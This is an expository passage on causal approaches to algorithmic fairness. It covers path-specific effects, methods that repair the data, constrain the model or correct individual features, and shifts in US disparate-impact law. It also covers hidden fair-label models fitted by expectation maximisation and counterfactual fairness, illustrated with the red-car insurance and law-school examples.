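Someone might accept that years at home can weaken an applicant, and so object to S → M → D but not to S → M → W → D. Measuring the effect of the first path alone requires M to take the value it would have for a woman when it influences the rating directly, and the value it would have for a man when it influences the strength test. Nobody has both values at once. Statisticians call a variable like M a *recanting witness* because it must reflect one value of S on one path and a different value on the other. According to a theorem that Zhang and colleagues take from earlier work, a path-specific effect in a graph without hidden common causes is identifiable exactly when there is no recanting witness.

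For example, half the men and half the women who apply to a builder are carpenters, and the rest are bricklayers. Each applicant takes a test in one trade, and 90% take it in their own. The builder hires exactly those whose test matches their trade. We want to find the effect of sex on the hiring decision along the path S → trade → D, keeping each applicant's test the same.

If sex has no influence on anyone's choice of trade, the effect is zero. If instead everyone would have chosen the other trade had they been of the other sex, changing sex along this path would switch each person's trade but not the test, and the share hired would fall from 90% to 10%, an effect of −80 percentage points. The recorded data are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine the effect. In the linear example, the effect along S → M → D could be calculated as −4 only because the equations assume the same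 coefficients for everyone.

Hidden common causes can also prevent identification. Zhang and colleagues deal with a recanting witness by deleting arrows into the decision until the effect becomes identifiable. Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success", since a model that is fair in the altered graph may be unfair in the real world. They would rather measure the hidden variable, if there is one, or calculate bounds. They also suggest limiting an identifiable effect that includes extra paths, but this works only if the extra paths don't offset the unfair one. If none of these options works, they prefer to admit failure and wait for a better method. Waiting seems right before claiming that discrimination has gone, although an organisation that must decide now may still prefer a model with fewer suspect arrows.

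### Repairing the data, constraining the model or correcting the person

Once people have agreed which paths are unfair, they can remove the effect of those paths in several ways. The three methods below were all tried on Adult, a set of American census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. All three teams treated both the direct influence of sex and its influence through marital status as unfair.

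Zhang and colleagues repair the training data. They leave the features unchanged and adjust the probability of a positive decision for each combination of values of the decision's parents. They use an optimiser to find the smallest change, measured by squared differences in the joint distribution, that keeps both the direct and the indirect effect within 5 points, and then generate a new dataset from the result. In Dutch census data, where the decision variable was occupation, the repair cut the direct effect from 22 points to the 5-point limit, and no further because the optimiser minimises the change.

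This repair doesn't alter the distribution of the features, so new applicants resemble those in the training data. This addresses Nabi and Shpitser's objection that a model trained on repaired data offers no guarantee for new applicants, because they still come from the unrepaired world. In the test on Adult, the effects also stayed below 5 points in predictions for people outside the training data. An older method, which alters the features until they no longer reveal sex, reduced the indirect effect to 5 points in the training data, but the effect was almost 17 points in the predictions.

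Nabi and Shpitser instead constrain the model, choosing the parameters that best fit the data while keeping the estimated path-specific effect within set bounds. The fitted model describes the hypothetical fair world closest to the real one. But a real applicant's years at home and strength score come from the unfair world, so the model averages over the values they might have had in place of the recorded ones. In the construction example, two women of the same age would get the same rating even if one was far stronger.

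This can make predictions much less accurate. On the Adult dataset, accuracy fell from 82% to 72%, below the roughly 76% achieved by predicting a low income for everyone. The loss was smaller on records of American defendants, where Nabi and Shpitser objected only to the direct path from race to predicted reoffending. Accuracy fell from 67.8% to 66.4%, compared with 64.0% when they left race out.

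Chiappa and Gillam avoid the averaging by correcting each person's features. Take a woman with 4 years at home and a strength score of 30. The linear model rates her at 50 − 3 − 8 + 15 = 54. Its equations also imply that her background variables are U_M = 4 − 2 = 2 and U_W = 30 + 10 + 4 = 44. The method keeps these values and recalculates the rest with S set to 0 on the unfair arrows, S → M and S → D:

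M = 0 + 2 = 2

W = −10 − 2 + 44 = 32

D = 50 − 0 − 4 + 16 = 62

Her rating rises by 8 points, the size of the unfair effect, and her own strength still counts.

The correction depends on the accuracy of the equations. If age affects women's marital status differently from men's and the model omits this, the error ends up in the background variables and carries information about sex back into the prediction. For non-linear problems, Chiappa and Gillam use neural networks to estimate the background variables, with a penalty that pushes the estimates for men and women towards the same distribution. When they added direct discrimination to the Berkeley data, their method reached 67.1% accuracy, compared with 67.9% for a model that used only department.

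| Method | What it changes | Unfair effect of sex on Adult | Accuracy on Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Recorded decisions | Through marital status: 17.5 points in the data, about 4 in predictions | About 80.5% after repair |
| Nabi and Shpitser | Parameters of the model | Odds ratio of 3.16 before, held between 0.95 and 1.05 | 82% before, 72% after |
| Chiappa and Gillam | Each person's features | No figure | 82.7% before, 79.4% after |

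These results don't show which method is best. Zhang and colleagues reduced every variable to two values and used an algorithm to find the graph, while the other two teams assumed a graph. Chiappa and Gillam's method never computes the unfair effect, so their higher accuracy could partly reflect unfairness that remains. Their accuracy also depends on when training stops, falling from 79.4% after 15,000 steps to 74.0% after 20,000. All these accuracies measure agreement with records that contain the unfair influence, so a fair model should lose some accuracy.

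### Disparate impact and business necessity

In American law, indirect paths fall under the doctrine of disparate impact, which can make an employer liable regardless of intent. The doctrine began with *Griggs*, the diploma case, in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act of 1991, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts.

The employer can defend the practice as a business necessity, which in the terms of Kilbertus and colleagues amounts to arguing that the diploma or the test is a resolving variable. The traditional rule is close to the sceptical default, because once a plaintiff shows that a practice causes a gap, the employer must justify it. But the law considers alternatives as well as whether a variable is resolving. Under the 1991 Act, a construction firm with a justified strength test can still lose if it refuses to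 adopt another test that serves it equally well and excludes fewer women.

The federal government moved sharply towards the benevolent default in June 2026, when the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion on the main federal law against employment discrimination. It declares that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces this law, are unconstitutional. Under the opinion, the law forbids only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer need only show that a practice "rationally serves a valid business purpose", and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are presumed to be job-related. According to the Justice Department, plaintiffs must also show that the specific practice caused the gap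 and name an equally effective alternative that would narrow it.

In causal terms, most hiring criteria would count as resolving variables by default, and the plaintiff would have to identify the discriminatory path. Showing a gap in the firm's overall hiring rates would not be enough.

The opinion does not change the statute or bind the courts, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) explains. Private lawsuits and state-law claims also remain possible, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). An employer that relied on the opinion alone could therefore still lose in court.

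Other agencies have gone in the same direction. A new federal credit rule removed disparate impact from the equal credit opportunity regulation, effective July 21 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). This bears directly on the zip-code example, though Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the new reading of the law. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact standard in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the health department has issued a similar rule (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

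Some of the technical remedies create a legal problem. Chiappa and Gillam's method adds 8 points to the applicant's rating because she is a woman, and the sceptic's model requires her sex as an input. The 1991 Act forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests by race or sex, and the Office of Legal Counsel objects to the EEOC's guidelines partly because they push employers into race-based decisions. A firm that corrects an indirect path this way could therefore face a disparate-treatment claim from the men it turns down.

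## A hidden fair decision behind a biased record

The corrections for indirect paths use the recorded decision, D, as the prediction target. D is a poor target if the record is wrong about who deserved a favorable decision, as in the distorted-record account of the hypothetical firm. A model could avoid repeating the record's errors by predicting the hidden fair decision, D_f, instead. But D_f is unobserved, so it has to be inferred from S, X and D, together with assumptions about how they relate to it.

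### Three naive Bayes classifiers

In *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification*, Calders and Verwer (2010) tried three ways of removing discrimination from naive Bayes, a very simple classifier. It measures how common each feature is among people labelled yes and among people labelled no, then multiplies the results as if the features were independent within each group. Suppose the two labels are equally frequent, a degree is twice as common among people labelled yes, and fluent French is three times as common. The classifier gives an applicant with both features odds of 2 × 3 = 6 to 1 of a yes, a probability of about 86%. If most of the French speakers learned French at university, the two features partly repeat the same evidence and 86% is too high.

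One method modifies the classifier's probability of a positive decision. Another trains separate classifiers for men and women and balances the two. The third adds a hidden variable for the unbiased label and estimates it with expectation maximisation.

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, explain how the balancing works. A program counts the men and women whom the pair of classifiers would accept. While men have the advantage, it makes small changes to the counts of yeses and noes that set each classifier's starting odds. If the pair accepts fewer people than were accepted in the original data, the program adds yeses for women; otherwise it removes yeses for men. This keeps the total number accepted close to the original. On the Adult census data, ordinary naive Bayes was 82.0% accurate and predicted a high income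 for men 35 percentage points more often than for women. The balanced pair was 82.5% accurate and had no gap.

The hidden-label version did less well in later tests by Choi and colleagues. On Adult, it agreed with the recorded income for 63% of people, compared with 82% for the balanced pair. On a German credit dataset the figures were 50% and 68%, and on COMPAS both agreed with about 88% of the records. On Adult, the average scores for men and women differed by 13 points with the hidden label and by 21 points with the balanced pair. The 21 points probably differ from the zero that Kamishima's team found because the balancing equalises yes-or-no decisions, whereas Choi's team compared average scores.

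The hidden label D_f is meant to disagree with a biased record in some cases, but on the Adult dataset it matched the record less well than predicting a low income for everyone, so it may no longer represent a fair decision at all. The procedure fits a hidden variable to explain why features occur together. If age and marital status are correlated for reasons unrelated to the decision, D_f can end up separating older married people from younger single ones.

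### A graph with D_f and a graph without it

Choi and colleagues kept the hidden label and dropped the naive Bayes assumption. In their graph, S and D_f both have arrows to X and to D, and no arrow connects S with D_f. The factorisation is

P(S, D_f, X, D) = P(S) P(D_f) P(X | S, D_f) P(D | S, D_f).

The graph allows any dependence among the features, so its assumptions are its two missing arrows. No arrow connects S and D_f, which makes them independent, so equal shares of men and women deserve a yes. The other missing arrow is between X and D, which means that the distortion of the record depends only on S and D_f. For example, among women who deserve a yes, the recruiters are as likely to reject one with a degree as one without.

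Choi's team use the graph only to state which variables are independent. The arrow D_f → X would be odd as a causal claim, since a fair decision about an applicant can't give her a degree.

They compare it with a graph that has no hidden variable and makes D itself independent of S, by drawing S → X ← D:

P(S, X, D) = P(S) P(D) P(X | S, D).

The graph with D_f can always fit the data at least as well, because it contains the other graph as a special case. Nobody observes D_f, so the probability of a record is a sum over its two values:

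P(s, x, d) = P(s) Σ_{d_f} P(d_f) P(x | s, d_f) P(d | s, d_f).

If D always equals D_f, the last factor is 1 when d_f = d and 0 otherwise. The only term left in the sum is P(s) P(d) P(x | s, d).

When the recorded rates differ between groups, the graph with D_f fits strictly better. Choi's team generated synthetic data with the following chances of a recorded yes, where S = 1 is a minority group that makes up 30% of people:

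| | S = 1 | S = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Deserves a yes (D_f = 1, half of each group) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Does not deserve a yes (D_f = 0, half of each group) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| All | 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.45 | 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.65 |

The graph without D_f must assign both groups the same rate, and the best-fitting rate is the overall average of 0.59. Even if that graph describes the features perfectly, a typical dataset of 1,000 people is about 30 million times as probable under the graph with D_f.

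That is overwhelming evidence that D depends on S, but it is no evidence that D_f exists, because an ordinary graph without D_f, with the arrows S → X, S → D and X → D, fits at least as well.

### Estimating a variable that nobody recorded

If the file contained D_f, we could estimate the probabilities in the graph just by counting. If we knew the probabilities, we could calculate how likely each person was to have deserved a yes. Expectation maximisation starts with a guess at the probabilities and alternates between these two calculations.

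Take a woman with a recorded no, and suppose the current guess is the table above, with women as S = 1. Her features are three times as common among deserving women as among undeserving ones. A recorded no has a probability of 0.2 if she deserved a yes and 0.9 if she didn't. Her odds of having deserved a yes are therefore

1 × 3 × 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67,

which is a probability of 40%. The procedure counts her as 0.4 of a deserving woman and 0.6 of an undeserving one, and does the same calculation for everyone else.

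It then re-estimates the probabilities from these fractions. The new value of P(D = 1 | D_f = 1, S = 1) is the sum of the fractions for women with a recorded yes, divided by the sum for all women. The new P(D_f = 1) is the average fraction over men and women together, which keeps D_f independent of S. It repeats the two steps until the probabilities converge. A new applicant has no recorded decision, so the model outputs R = P(D_f = 1 | X, S). A woman with the same features would get odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

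No round lowers the likelihood of the data, but the procedure can still settle on a poor answer. Favier, Calders and colleagues warn in *How to be fair?* (2024) that it may fail on Bayesian networks.

Nothing in the data indicates which value of D_f means "deserves a yes". If we swap its two values everywhere and change the probabilities to match, the likelihood stays the same but every recommendation is reversed. In the synthetic data we can even swap the values in one group only, because exactly half of each group deserves a yes. The share is still one half after the swap, so D_f remains independent of S. This one-group swap occurred in some of the runs that Choi and colleagues started from random guesses. The fitted chance of a recorded yes in group S = 0 was about 0.4 for people with D_f = 1 and close to 1 for people with D_f = 0. Such a model would recommend the wrong people in one group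 and the right people in the other.

Their remedy is to start by guessing that the record is correct, so D = D_f for everyone. They reason that D_f should equal D if the record is already fair, and should otherwise stay as close to D as fairness allows. From this starting point, the estimates came very close to the true table. However, starting values of exactly zero or one would never change. If the guess gives a deserving person zero chance of a recorded no, the procedure counts everyone with a recorded no as undeserving, and the next estimate is zero again. The starting values therefore have to be slightly off zero and one, such as 0.01 and 0.99.

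Random starts gave almost the same likelihood as this one. With ten features, the average log-likelihoods per record were −7.024 and −7.022, so likelihood alone is a poor guide to which solution is right. This starting point works because it adds the assumption that, in both groups, a recorded yes is evidence that the person deserved one.

### Many fair decisions can fit the same file

The deeper problem is that the graph has too many unknowns, and a larger file would not solve it. Suppose X has k possible values. The data then consist of 4k probabilities, one for each combination of S, D and X. These must sum to 1, so only 4k − 1 of them are free. The graph has one parameter for S, one for D_f, four for D and 4(k − 1) for X, for a total of 4k + 2. That is three more than the number of free probabilities, whatever the value of k.

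For example, suppose that in the synthetic table 80% of deserving people and 20% of undeserving people have a degree, in both groups. Half of each group then has one. In the table, 66% of women with a degree and 24% of women without one have a recorded yes, compared with 80% and 50% of men, respectively. Another possible explanation is that everyone with a degree deserves a yes and nobody else does. The chances of a recorded yes would then be 66% for deserving women and 24% for undeserving women, and 80% and 50% for men. Both explanations fit the table perfectly, but a woman with a degree gets a score of 0.8 under the first and 1 under the second.

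Even the share of people who deserve a yes could be different. Call this share p. Write α for the chance of a recorded yes among deserving people in a group, β for the chance among undeserving people, and assume that α is at least as large as β. The recorded rate for people with any given features is a mixture of α and β, so α can't be lower than the highest such rate. The group's overall rate is αp + β(1 − p), which is at least αp. Therefore

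p ≤ (overall rate of yes) / (highest rate of yes).

For women this gives p ≤ 0.45 / 0.66, or 68%. For men, the same argument applied to noes gives 1 − p ≤ 0.35 / 0.5, or 70%, so p is at least 30%. Favier and colleagues prove that any value in such a range can produce the data, so the file is consistent with anywhere from 30% to 68% of people deserving a yes.

Further assumptions can remove this freedom. With two yes-or-no features, X has four possible combinations, and the count is as follows:

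| Assumptions | Unknowns in the model | Free numbers in the data |
|---|---|---|
| D_f is independent of S | 30 | 15 |
| Also, D is independent of X given D_f and S | 18 | 15 |
| Also, the two features are independent of each other given D_f and S | 14 | 15 |

The last row is naive Bayes. Having fewer unknowns than free numbers doesn't prove that the data determine D_f, but a theorem in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2026) covers this case. The theorem applies when a hidden variable is independent of S and influences three recorded variables, or groups of variables, that are otherwise independent of one another. Here the three are D and the two features. If at least two of the three each have at least as many values as the hidden variable, the data determine all the probabilities, except for which value of the hidden variable is which.

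The theorem is *generic*, meaning it can fail for special parameter values, such as when a feature is unrelated to D_f or a share is exactly one half. The second case is why D_f could switch in a single group in the synthetic data.

The naive Bayes assumption fits real features badly but helps identify D_f. Choi and colleagues replace it with a *probabilistic circuit*, a network of sums and products that can represent complicated dependence among features and still compute P(D_f | X, S) exactly. They learn the circuit's structure from the data. Any independence built into that structure reduces the number of unknowns, but they don't prove that it reduces them enough to identify D_f.

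### Equal average scores and unequal decisions

In this model the average score is the same in every group. Averaging R over the features of group s gives

Σ_x P(x | s) P(D_f = 1 | x, s) = P(D_f = 1 | s) = P(D_f = 1).

The equality can disappear when an employer turns scores into decisions, usually by accepting everyone above a threshold. Suppose 60% of men and 60% of women deserve a yes. The women's features predict D_f exactly, so 60% of women score 1 and the rest score 0. The men's features don't help predict D_f, so every man scores 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the employer accepts 60% of the women and all of the men. If only 40% of each group deserved a yes, it would accept 40% of the women and none of the men.

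The features can be less extreme. In an example from Kamishima and colleagues, a single feature is present in 50% of deserving and 20% of undeserving people in one group, and in 40% of deserving and 30% of undeserving people in the other. If 60% of each group deserves a yes, a threshold of 0.5 accepts 38% of the first group and everyone in the second.

An employer could keep the shares equal by using each applicant's score as their chance of acceptance in a lottery, but few employers would want to do this. Kamishima's team instead adjusts the classifier until its actual decisions are independent of S. On the Adult dataset, a naive Bayes model that made income independent of sex only within its own probabilities still made decisions with a 16-point gap between men and women. Adjusting for the decisions reduced the gap to 0.2 points and raised accuracy from 82.0% to 83.7%.

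Thresholds also show how little the hidden variable changes within a group. If r is the chance that a person with given features has a recorded yes, the graph implies

r = β + (α − β)R.

As long as α is larger than β, a higher r means a higher R within each group, so the correction never changes the ranking among women or among men. In the synthetic table, accepting people with R of at least 0.5 is the same as accepting women with r of at least 0.45 and men with r of at least 0.65. Favier and colleagues draw the same conclusion for label bias in general, and add that nobody can tell which pair of thresholds is right without further information.

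### Tests on real and synthetic data

Choi and colleagues compared their circuit with the naive Bayes version and with a circuit that has no hidden variable. Each cell below gives the agreement with the recorded decision, followed by the gap between groups in average score:

| Dataset | D_f with a circuit | D_f with naive Bayes | Circuit without D_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 88.1%, 0.9 points | 88.1%, 3.6 points | 87.7%, 2.4 points |
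| Adult | 82.2%, 2.8 points | 63.4%, 13.2 points | 83.1%, 8.4 points |
| German credit | 64.7%, 5.6 points | 49.9%, 8.1 points | 68.0%, 5.0 points |

All three models make the decision independent of S by construction, so every gap would be zero, apart from chance, if the models fit the data perfectly. The remaining gaps largely reflect how badly each model fits. Naive Bayes does worst, as expected, since the features are correlated.

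Most of the improvement in fit came from the circuit. On Adult, replacing naive Bayes with a circuit raised the average log-likelihood per record by 0.55, while adding D_f to the circuit raised it by 0.018. On the German data, which cover just 1,000 people, the improvement from D_f was not statistically significant.

Methods without a hidden variable did about as well on these measures. Choi's team tested three ways of constraining or reweighting a logistic regression. On Adult, all three had gaps of 0.7 to 1.9 points, smaller than the gap for the circuit with D_f, and agreement of 78.6% to 82.1%.

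The synthetic data allow a better test because the true D_f is known. On datasets with 10 to 30 features, the circuit with D_f predicted the fair decision more accurately than the other methods, and beat one of the logistic regressions by about 17 percentage points on average. But these data came from the structure the model assumes, with D_f independent of S and the distortion independent of X. The result therefore shows that the fitting procedure can recover a fair decision when these assumptions hold, but not that real data contain one.

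Kamishima and colleagues instead generated data in which the fair label depended on 18 features and the recorded label depended on two more, which also determined S. The balanced pair of naive Bayes classifiers, which has no hidden variable, predicted the fair label with 93.2% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for ordinary naive Bayes. It was less accurate on the recorded label, at 90.8% compared with 96.5%. A method can therefore predict the fair decision more accurately without modelling it, at least when that decision is independent of S.

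### Is the fair decision independent of S?

The premise that equal shares of each group deserve a yes is sometimes testable. The range for p has to be the same for men and women, so if the two ranges don't overlap, the model is wrong. Favier and colleagues give an example with 100 applicants:

| | Men with a yes | Women with a yes |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's degree | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 |
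| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 |
| All | 45 of 63 | 10 of 37 |

If these rates are exact, the men's record must be accurate, because some men always get a yes and others never do. The share of men who deserve a yes is then 45/63, or 71%. For women, it is at most (10/37) / (6/9), or 41%. Either a smaller share of women deserve a yes, or the distortion depends on something besides sex.

The same file is consistent with a competing premise, that men and women *with the same degree* are equally deserving. At every level of education, the women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. We would see this if the men's record was accurate and the recruiters rejected a third of the deserving women at random.

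The test is fragile on real data because it depends on the highest rate in any category. A dataset with many features has categories containing only a few people, where a rate of 100% can easily arise by chance.

Passing the test proves little either. Suppose the firm's file is accurate, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women deserved a yes. Unless the features rule it out, a model that assumes equal shares can set p to one half. It then implies that the recruiters rejected a fifth of the deserving women and accepted a fifth of the undeserving men. These figures match the distorted-record account, so the model would indicate discrimination even though the file is accurate.

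Whether the premise is reasonable depends partly on what "fair" means. If the women have less experience, a recruiter who treats everyone alike will accept fewer of them, so the decisions will depend on S. Someone who considers their lack of experience unjust might want D_f to represent the decision in a world without that injustice, where equal shares would be more plausible.

On the Adult data, the fitted model of Choi and colleagues implies that about 60% of the women with D_f = 1 have a recorded income below the $50,000 line. Adult records incomes rather than someone's judgement of them, so D_f has to mean something like the income people would have had if men and women were equally likely to earn more than $50,000. It can't be a correction of clerical errors. The 60% arises largely because the model assumes this equal likelihood, while far fewer women than men in the data had high incomes.

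Other hidden-variable methods differ on whether the hidden variable should be independent of S. *Don't Throw it Away!*, a 2022 paper on learning from people who never received a label, also looks for hidden information that is independent of S. *BaBE* (2023) uses expectation maximisation to estimate a legitimate hidden variable that may correlate with S.

### Getting the error rates from outside the file

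Even mild label bias can do serious harm. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports an experiment that changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative before training. The models' true positive rate for that group fell sharply, and even weak label noise made it better to leave the group out of the training data.

Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, use a hidden fair label too, but they don't try to learn the error rates and the classifier together from the biased file. They point out that the best classifier would then be unidentifiable. Instead, the user supplies the rates from background knowledge, or estimates them from a small sample that has both biased and unbiased labels. A neural network predicts R, and the program converts it into a prediction of the recorded label. With the women's rates from the synthetic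 table, an R of 0.75 becomes

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625.

Training adjusts the network until these converted predictions match the record. To score a new applicant, the user drops the conversion and keeps R.

If the error rates are known, the model also no longer has to assume equal shares. Knowing the four rates reduces the number of unknowns from 4k + 2 to 4k − 2. Letting p differ between men and women adds one, for a total of 4k − 1, which equals the number of free values in the data. Adriaensen's team tested this on synthetic data in which the fair label depended on S. Their method kept the legitimate gap between the groups and removed the rest, while the methods that enforced demographic parity removed the whole gap. When the true error rate was 0.3, the method was most accurate when given that value, and small errors in the rate reduced accuracy only slightly.

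A firm could obtain the rates by asking a careful panel to reassess a few hundred old applications without knowing the applicants' sex. The rates would be only as accurate as the panel's judgments, and the distortion would still have to be independent of the features.

A dataset on 856 students offers a rare check against real human bias because it has two sets of labels. One set records whether each student passed an exam. The other contains people's predictions of whether each student would pass, based on the student's features, after researchers had primed them in a way that biased them against boys. The benchmark *ABCFair* (2024) uses the dataset because it has both sets of labels. The exam results may reflect other injustices, but they don't depend on the annotators' opinions.

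Adriaensen's team trained on the biased predictions and treated the error rates as known, which gave their method information that an employer would usually lack. The method predicted the exam results better than the other bias-reducing methods did, but not as well as a model trained on the results themselves. A simpler version, which assumed that the annotators never wrongly predicted a pass, did better still. Only 149 students had failed, so the rate of such errors was hard to estimate. The other methods looked better when they were judged against the biased labels. Measuring accuracy against a biased record can therefore rank methods in the wrong order, and this is the only kind of accuracy that can be measured with COMPAS, Adult and the German data.

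## Hidden personal traits behind biased features

The hidden fair decision, D_f, corrects the target that a model learns to predict. Another approach keeps the recorded outcome D as the target and corrects the inputs. It assumes that the features X mix two influences, the sensitive attribute S and a hidden personal trait U, such as ability or caution. The graph therefore contains S → X ← U, and a fair model should use only U. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) sets out this approach and the criterion of the same name.

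### The red car

In their main example, an insurer wants to predict the cost of a driver's accidents, D. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to choose red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The graph is S → X ← U → D, the same as for the music degree with one unfairly marked test. Here is a linear version with invented numbers:

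X = 2S + U and D = 100U.

X measures how red the car is. U is the driver's aggressiveness, with mean zero and variance one. D is the cost in dollars above or below the average. Half of the drivers are in group S = 1.

Suppose the insurer leaves race out and predicts D from X alone. The least-squares slope is the covariance of X and D divided by the variance of X, which is 100 / (4 × 1/4 + 1) = 50. The premium, also measured from the average, is R = 50X − 50. Cars in the group S = 1 are 2 points redder on average, so members of that group pay $100 more on average for the same number of accidents.

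If the insurer includes race, the regression can undo race's influence on the car, as it undid the unfair marking of the music test. The result is R = 100X − 200S, which equals 100U. Both groups now pay the same on average, and the prediction is exact.

### Counterfactual fairness in three steps

Write R(s′) for the output a person would get if S were s′. A model is counterfactually fair if

P(R(s) = r | X = x, S = s) = P(R(s′) = r | X = x, S = s)

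for all features x, all values s and s′ of the sensitive attribute, and all outputs r. Kusner and colleagues compute the right-hand side in three steps. Take a driver with S = 1 and X = 3:

1. Infer U from what we know about her. Her car is 3 points red and her group accounts for 2 of them, so U = 1.
2. Change S. An intervention sets S to 0 and leaves U and the other equations alone.
3. Recompute everything that depends on S. Her car would have been X = 0 + 1 = 1, and the model gets this new value.

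The model without race charges her 50 × 3 − 50 = $100 above the average, but would have charged her 50 × 1 − 50 = $0 above it if she had belonged to the other group. The model with race charges $100 above the average in both cases, so it is counterfactually fair. When the evidence doesn't determine U exactly, the first step gives a probability distribution for U, and the criterion compares two distributions of R.

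This comparison is between one person in two situations, so its results can look odd when we compare two people. If two drivers have equally red cars (X = 3), the fair model charges the driver with S = 1 $100 and the driver with S = 0 $300. The driver with S = 0 has no reason other than aggression to like red, so the car is stronger evidence of aggression. An audit experiment that changed only the race on the form, and not the car, would classify the model as discriminatory.

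Kusner and colleagues also consider a weaker criterion, which only requires the average output to be the same under do(S = 0) and do(S = 1). They reject it because opposite effects on different people can cancel out in the average, as they did in the history and physics departments.

### Which inputs are safe

A model is counterfactually fair if none of its inputs is a descendant of S. To prove this, let W be the set of inputs and let R = g(W). Changing S replaces only the equation for S, so it can affect other variables only if they are descendants of S. For any fixed value u of the background variables, W therefore takes the same value w(u) under s and s′, and R equals g(w(u)) in both cases. The first of the three steps uses the same evidence for both sides of the definition, so both sides have the same distribution of u and therefore the same distribution of R.

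The background variables U have no arrows into them, so they cannot be descendants of S, and any function of U alone is counterfactually fair. A formula that uses S and a descendant of S can also be counterfactually fair. In 100X − 200S, for example, the effects of S and its descendant X cancel.

This cancellation happened automatically because race had no influence on accidents. Suppose instead that a university predicts its graduates' career success from their grades, and that discrimination affects both:

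X = αS + βU and D = γU + ηS.

A regression on X and S now reproduces D exactly, including the term ηS, so changing S from 0 to 1 changes the prediction by η. The same problem arises if S influences D through X. In another of Kusner's examples, race affects where people live, and police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods, so D = γU + θX. The regression then gives (γ + θβ)U + θαS. In both cases the remedy is to infer U from X and S, then train a model to predict D from U alone.

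The theorem also permits some inputs that seem unfair. If the graph has an arrow from a mother's race to her child's race, the mother's race is not a descendant of S, so a lender could use it. Kusner and colleagues reply that anyone who protects a person's race should protect its causes too.

A more serious objection is that counterfactual fairness may cost lenders money. Suppose prejudiced employers refuse to hire some qualified people, who then default on their loans because they have no income. A lender that predicted defaults perfectly would satisfy equalized odds but not counterfactual fairness, since some of those people would have repaid if their race had been different. Kusner and colleagues accept that banks may find it unfair to have to lend at a rate that doesn't match the chance of repayment. They hope that fair lending will eventually help change the conditions that cause the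 defaults.

### Three levels of assumption and the law-school study

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to find safe inputs, ordered from weakest to strongest assumptions. Level 1 uses only recorded features that S does not influence. This requires little causal knowledge, but few features qualify when S is race or sex. In Level 2, the modeler assumes a hidden trait that influences the features with some randomness, and infers a probability distribution for it. Level 3 treats each feature as a fixed function of its recorded causes plus an error term, and uses the error as an input.

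They tried all three on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They wanted to predict a student's first-year average grade from undergraduate grades (GPA) and the entrance exam score (LSAT), without bias by race or sex. They believed that race and sex influence both features, so they could use neither at Level 1.

For Level 2, they assumed a trait K, called knowledge, with a standard normal distribution. In their model, K, race and sex influence GPA, LSAT and the first-year grade. They inferred K for each student and used it as the only input.

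The Level 3 method predicts GPA and LSAT scores from race and sex, then uses the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted scores) as inputs. A student who scores 35 in a group with a predicted score of 30 has a residual of 5, as does a student who scores 43 in a group predicted to score 38.

| Model | Inputs | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
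| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Level 3 | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

The Level 2 model's error is about 6% higher than the full model's, and the Level 3 model's is about 5% higher. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable if race and sex influence first-year grades, because the fair models are not allowed to use that influence.

Kusner's team then checked the first two models for counterfactual fairness. They assumed that the Level 2 equations were true, generated the scores each student would have had with a different race or sex, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted the predictions of both models, but the unaware model was closer to fair. Leaving race out helps here, unlike in the red-car example, because the equations include a direct arrow from race to first-year grades, which the full model learns. Changing sex made little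 difference because sex had little influence on GPA or LSAT in the fitted equations.

This check can't show that the equations are right. Kusner and colleagues say that infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, even data from experiments, and that such models should be considered provisional.

Even with the right equations, a school can only estimate K. Suppose a test measures K exactly for men, while women's scores also contain random noise with the same variance as K. The best estimate of K is the score for a man but half the score for a woman. A man with K = 2 gets an estimate of 2. If he had been a woman, his score would still have averaged 2, but the estimate would have averaged 1. The theorem covers functions of K, so it doesn't guarantee that a model using the estimate would treat him the same if he were a woman.

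### Replacing the inputs or the target

The law-school model resembles the model with D_f from Choi and colleagues. Both infer a hidden variable from S and X and assume that it is independent of S. But the model from Choi and colleagues predicts D_f itself, while the law-school model uses K to predict recorded grades, and this difference matters when those grades are biased. Suppose law professors give one group, a fifth of all students, 10 points less than they deserve. A model that predicts recorded grades from K averages over both groups, so it removes the gap that the bias created but predicts 2 points too little for everyone. A model that recovered the fair grade would remove this error too.

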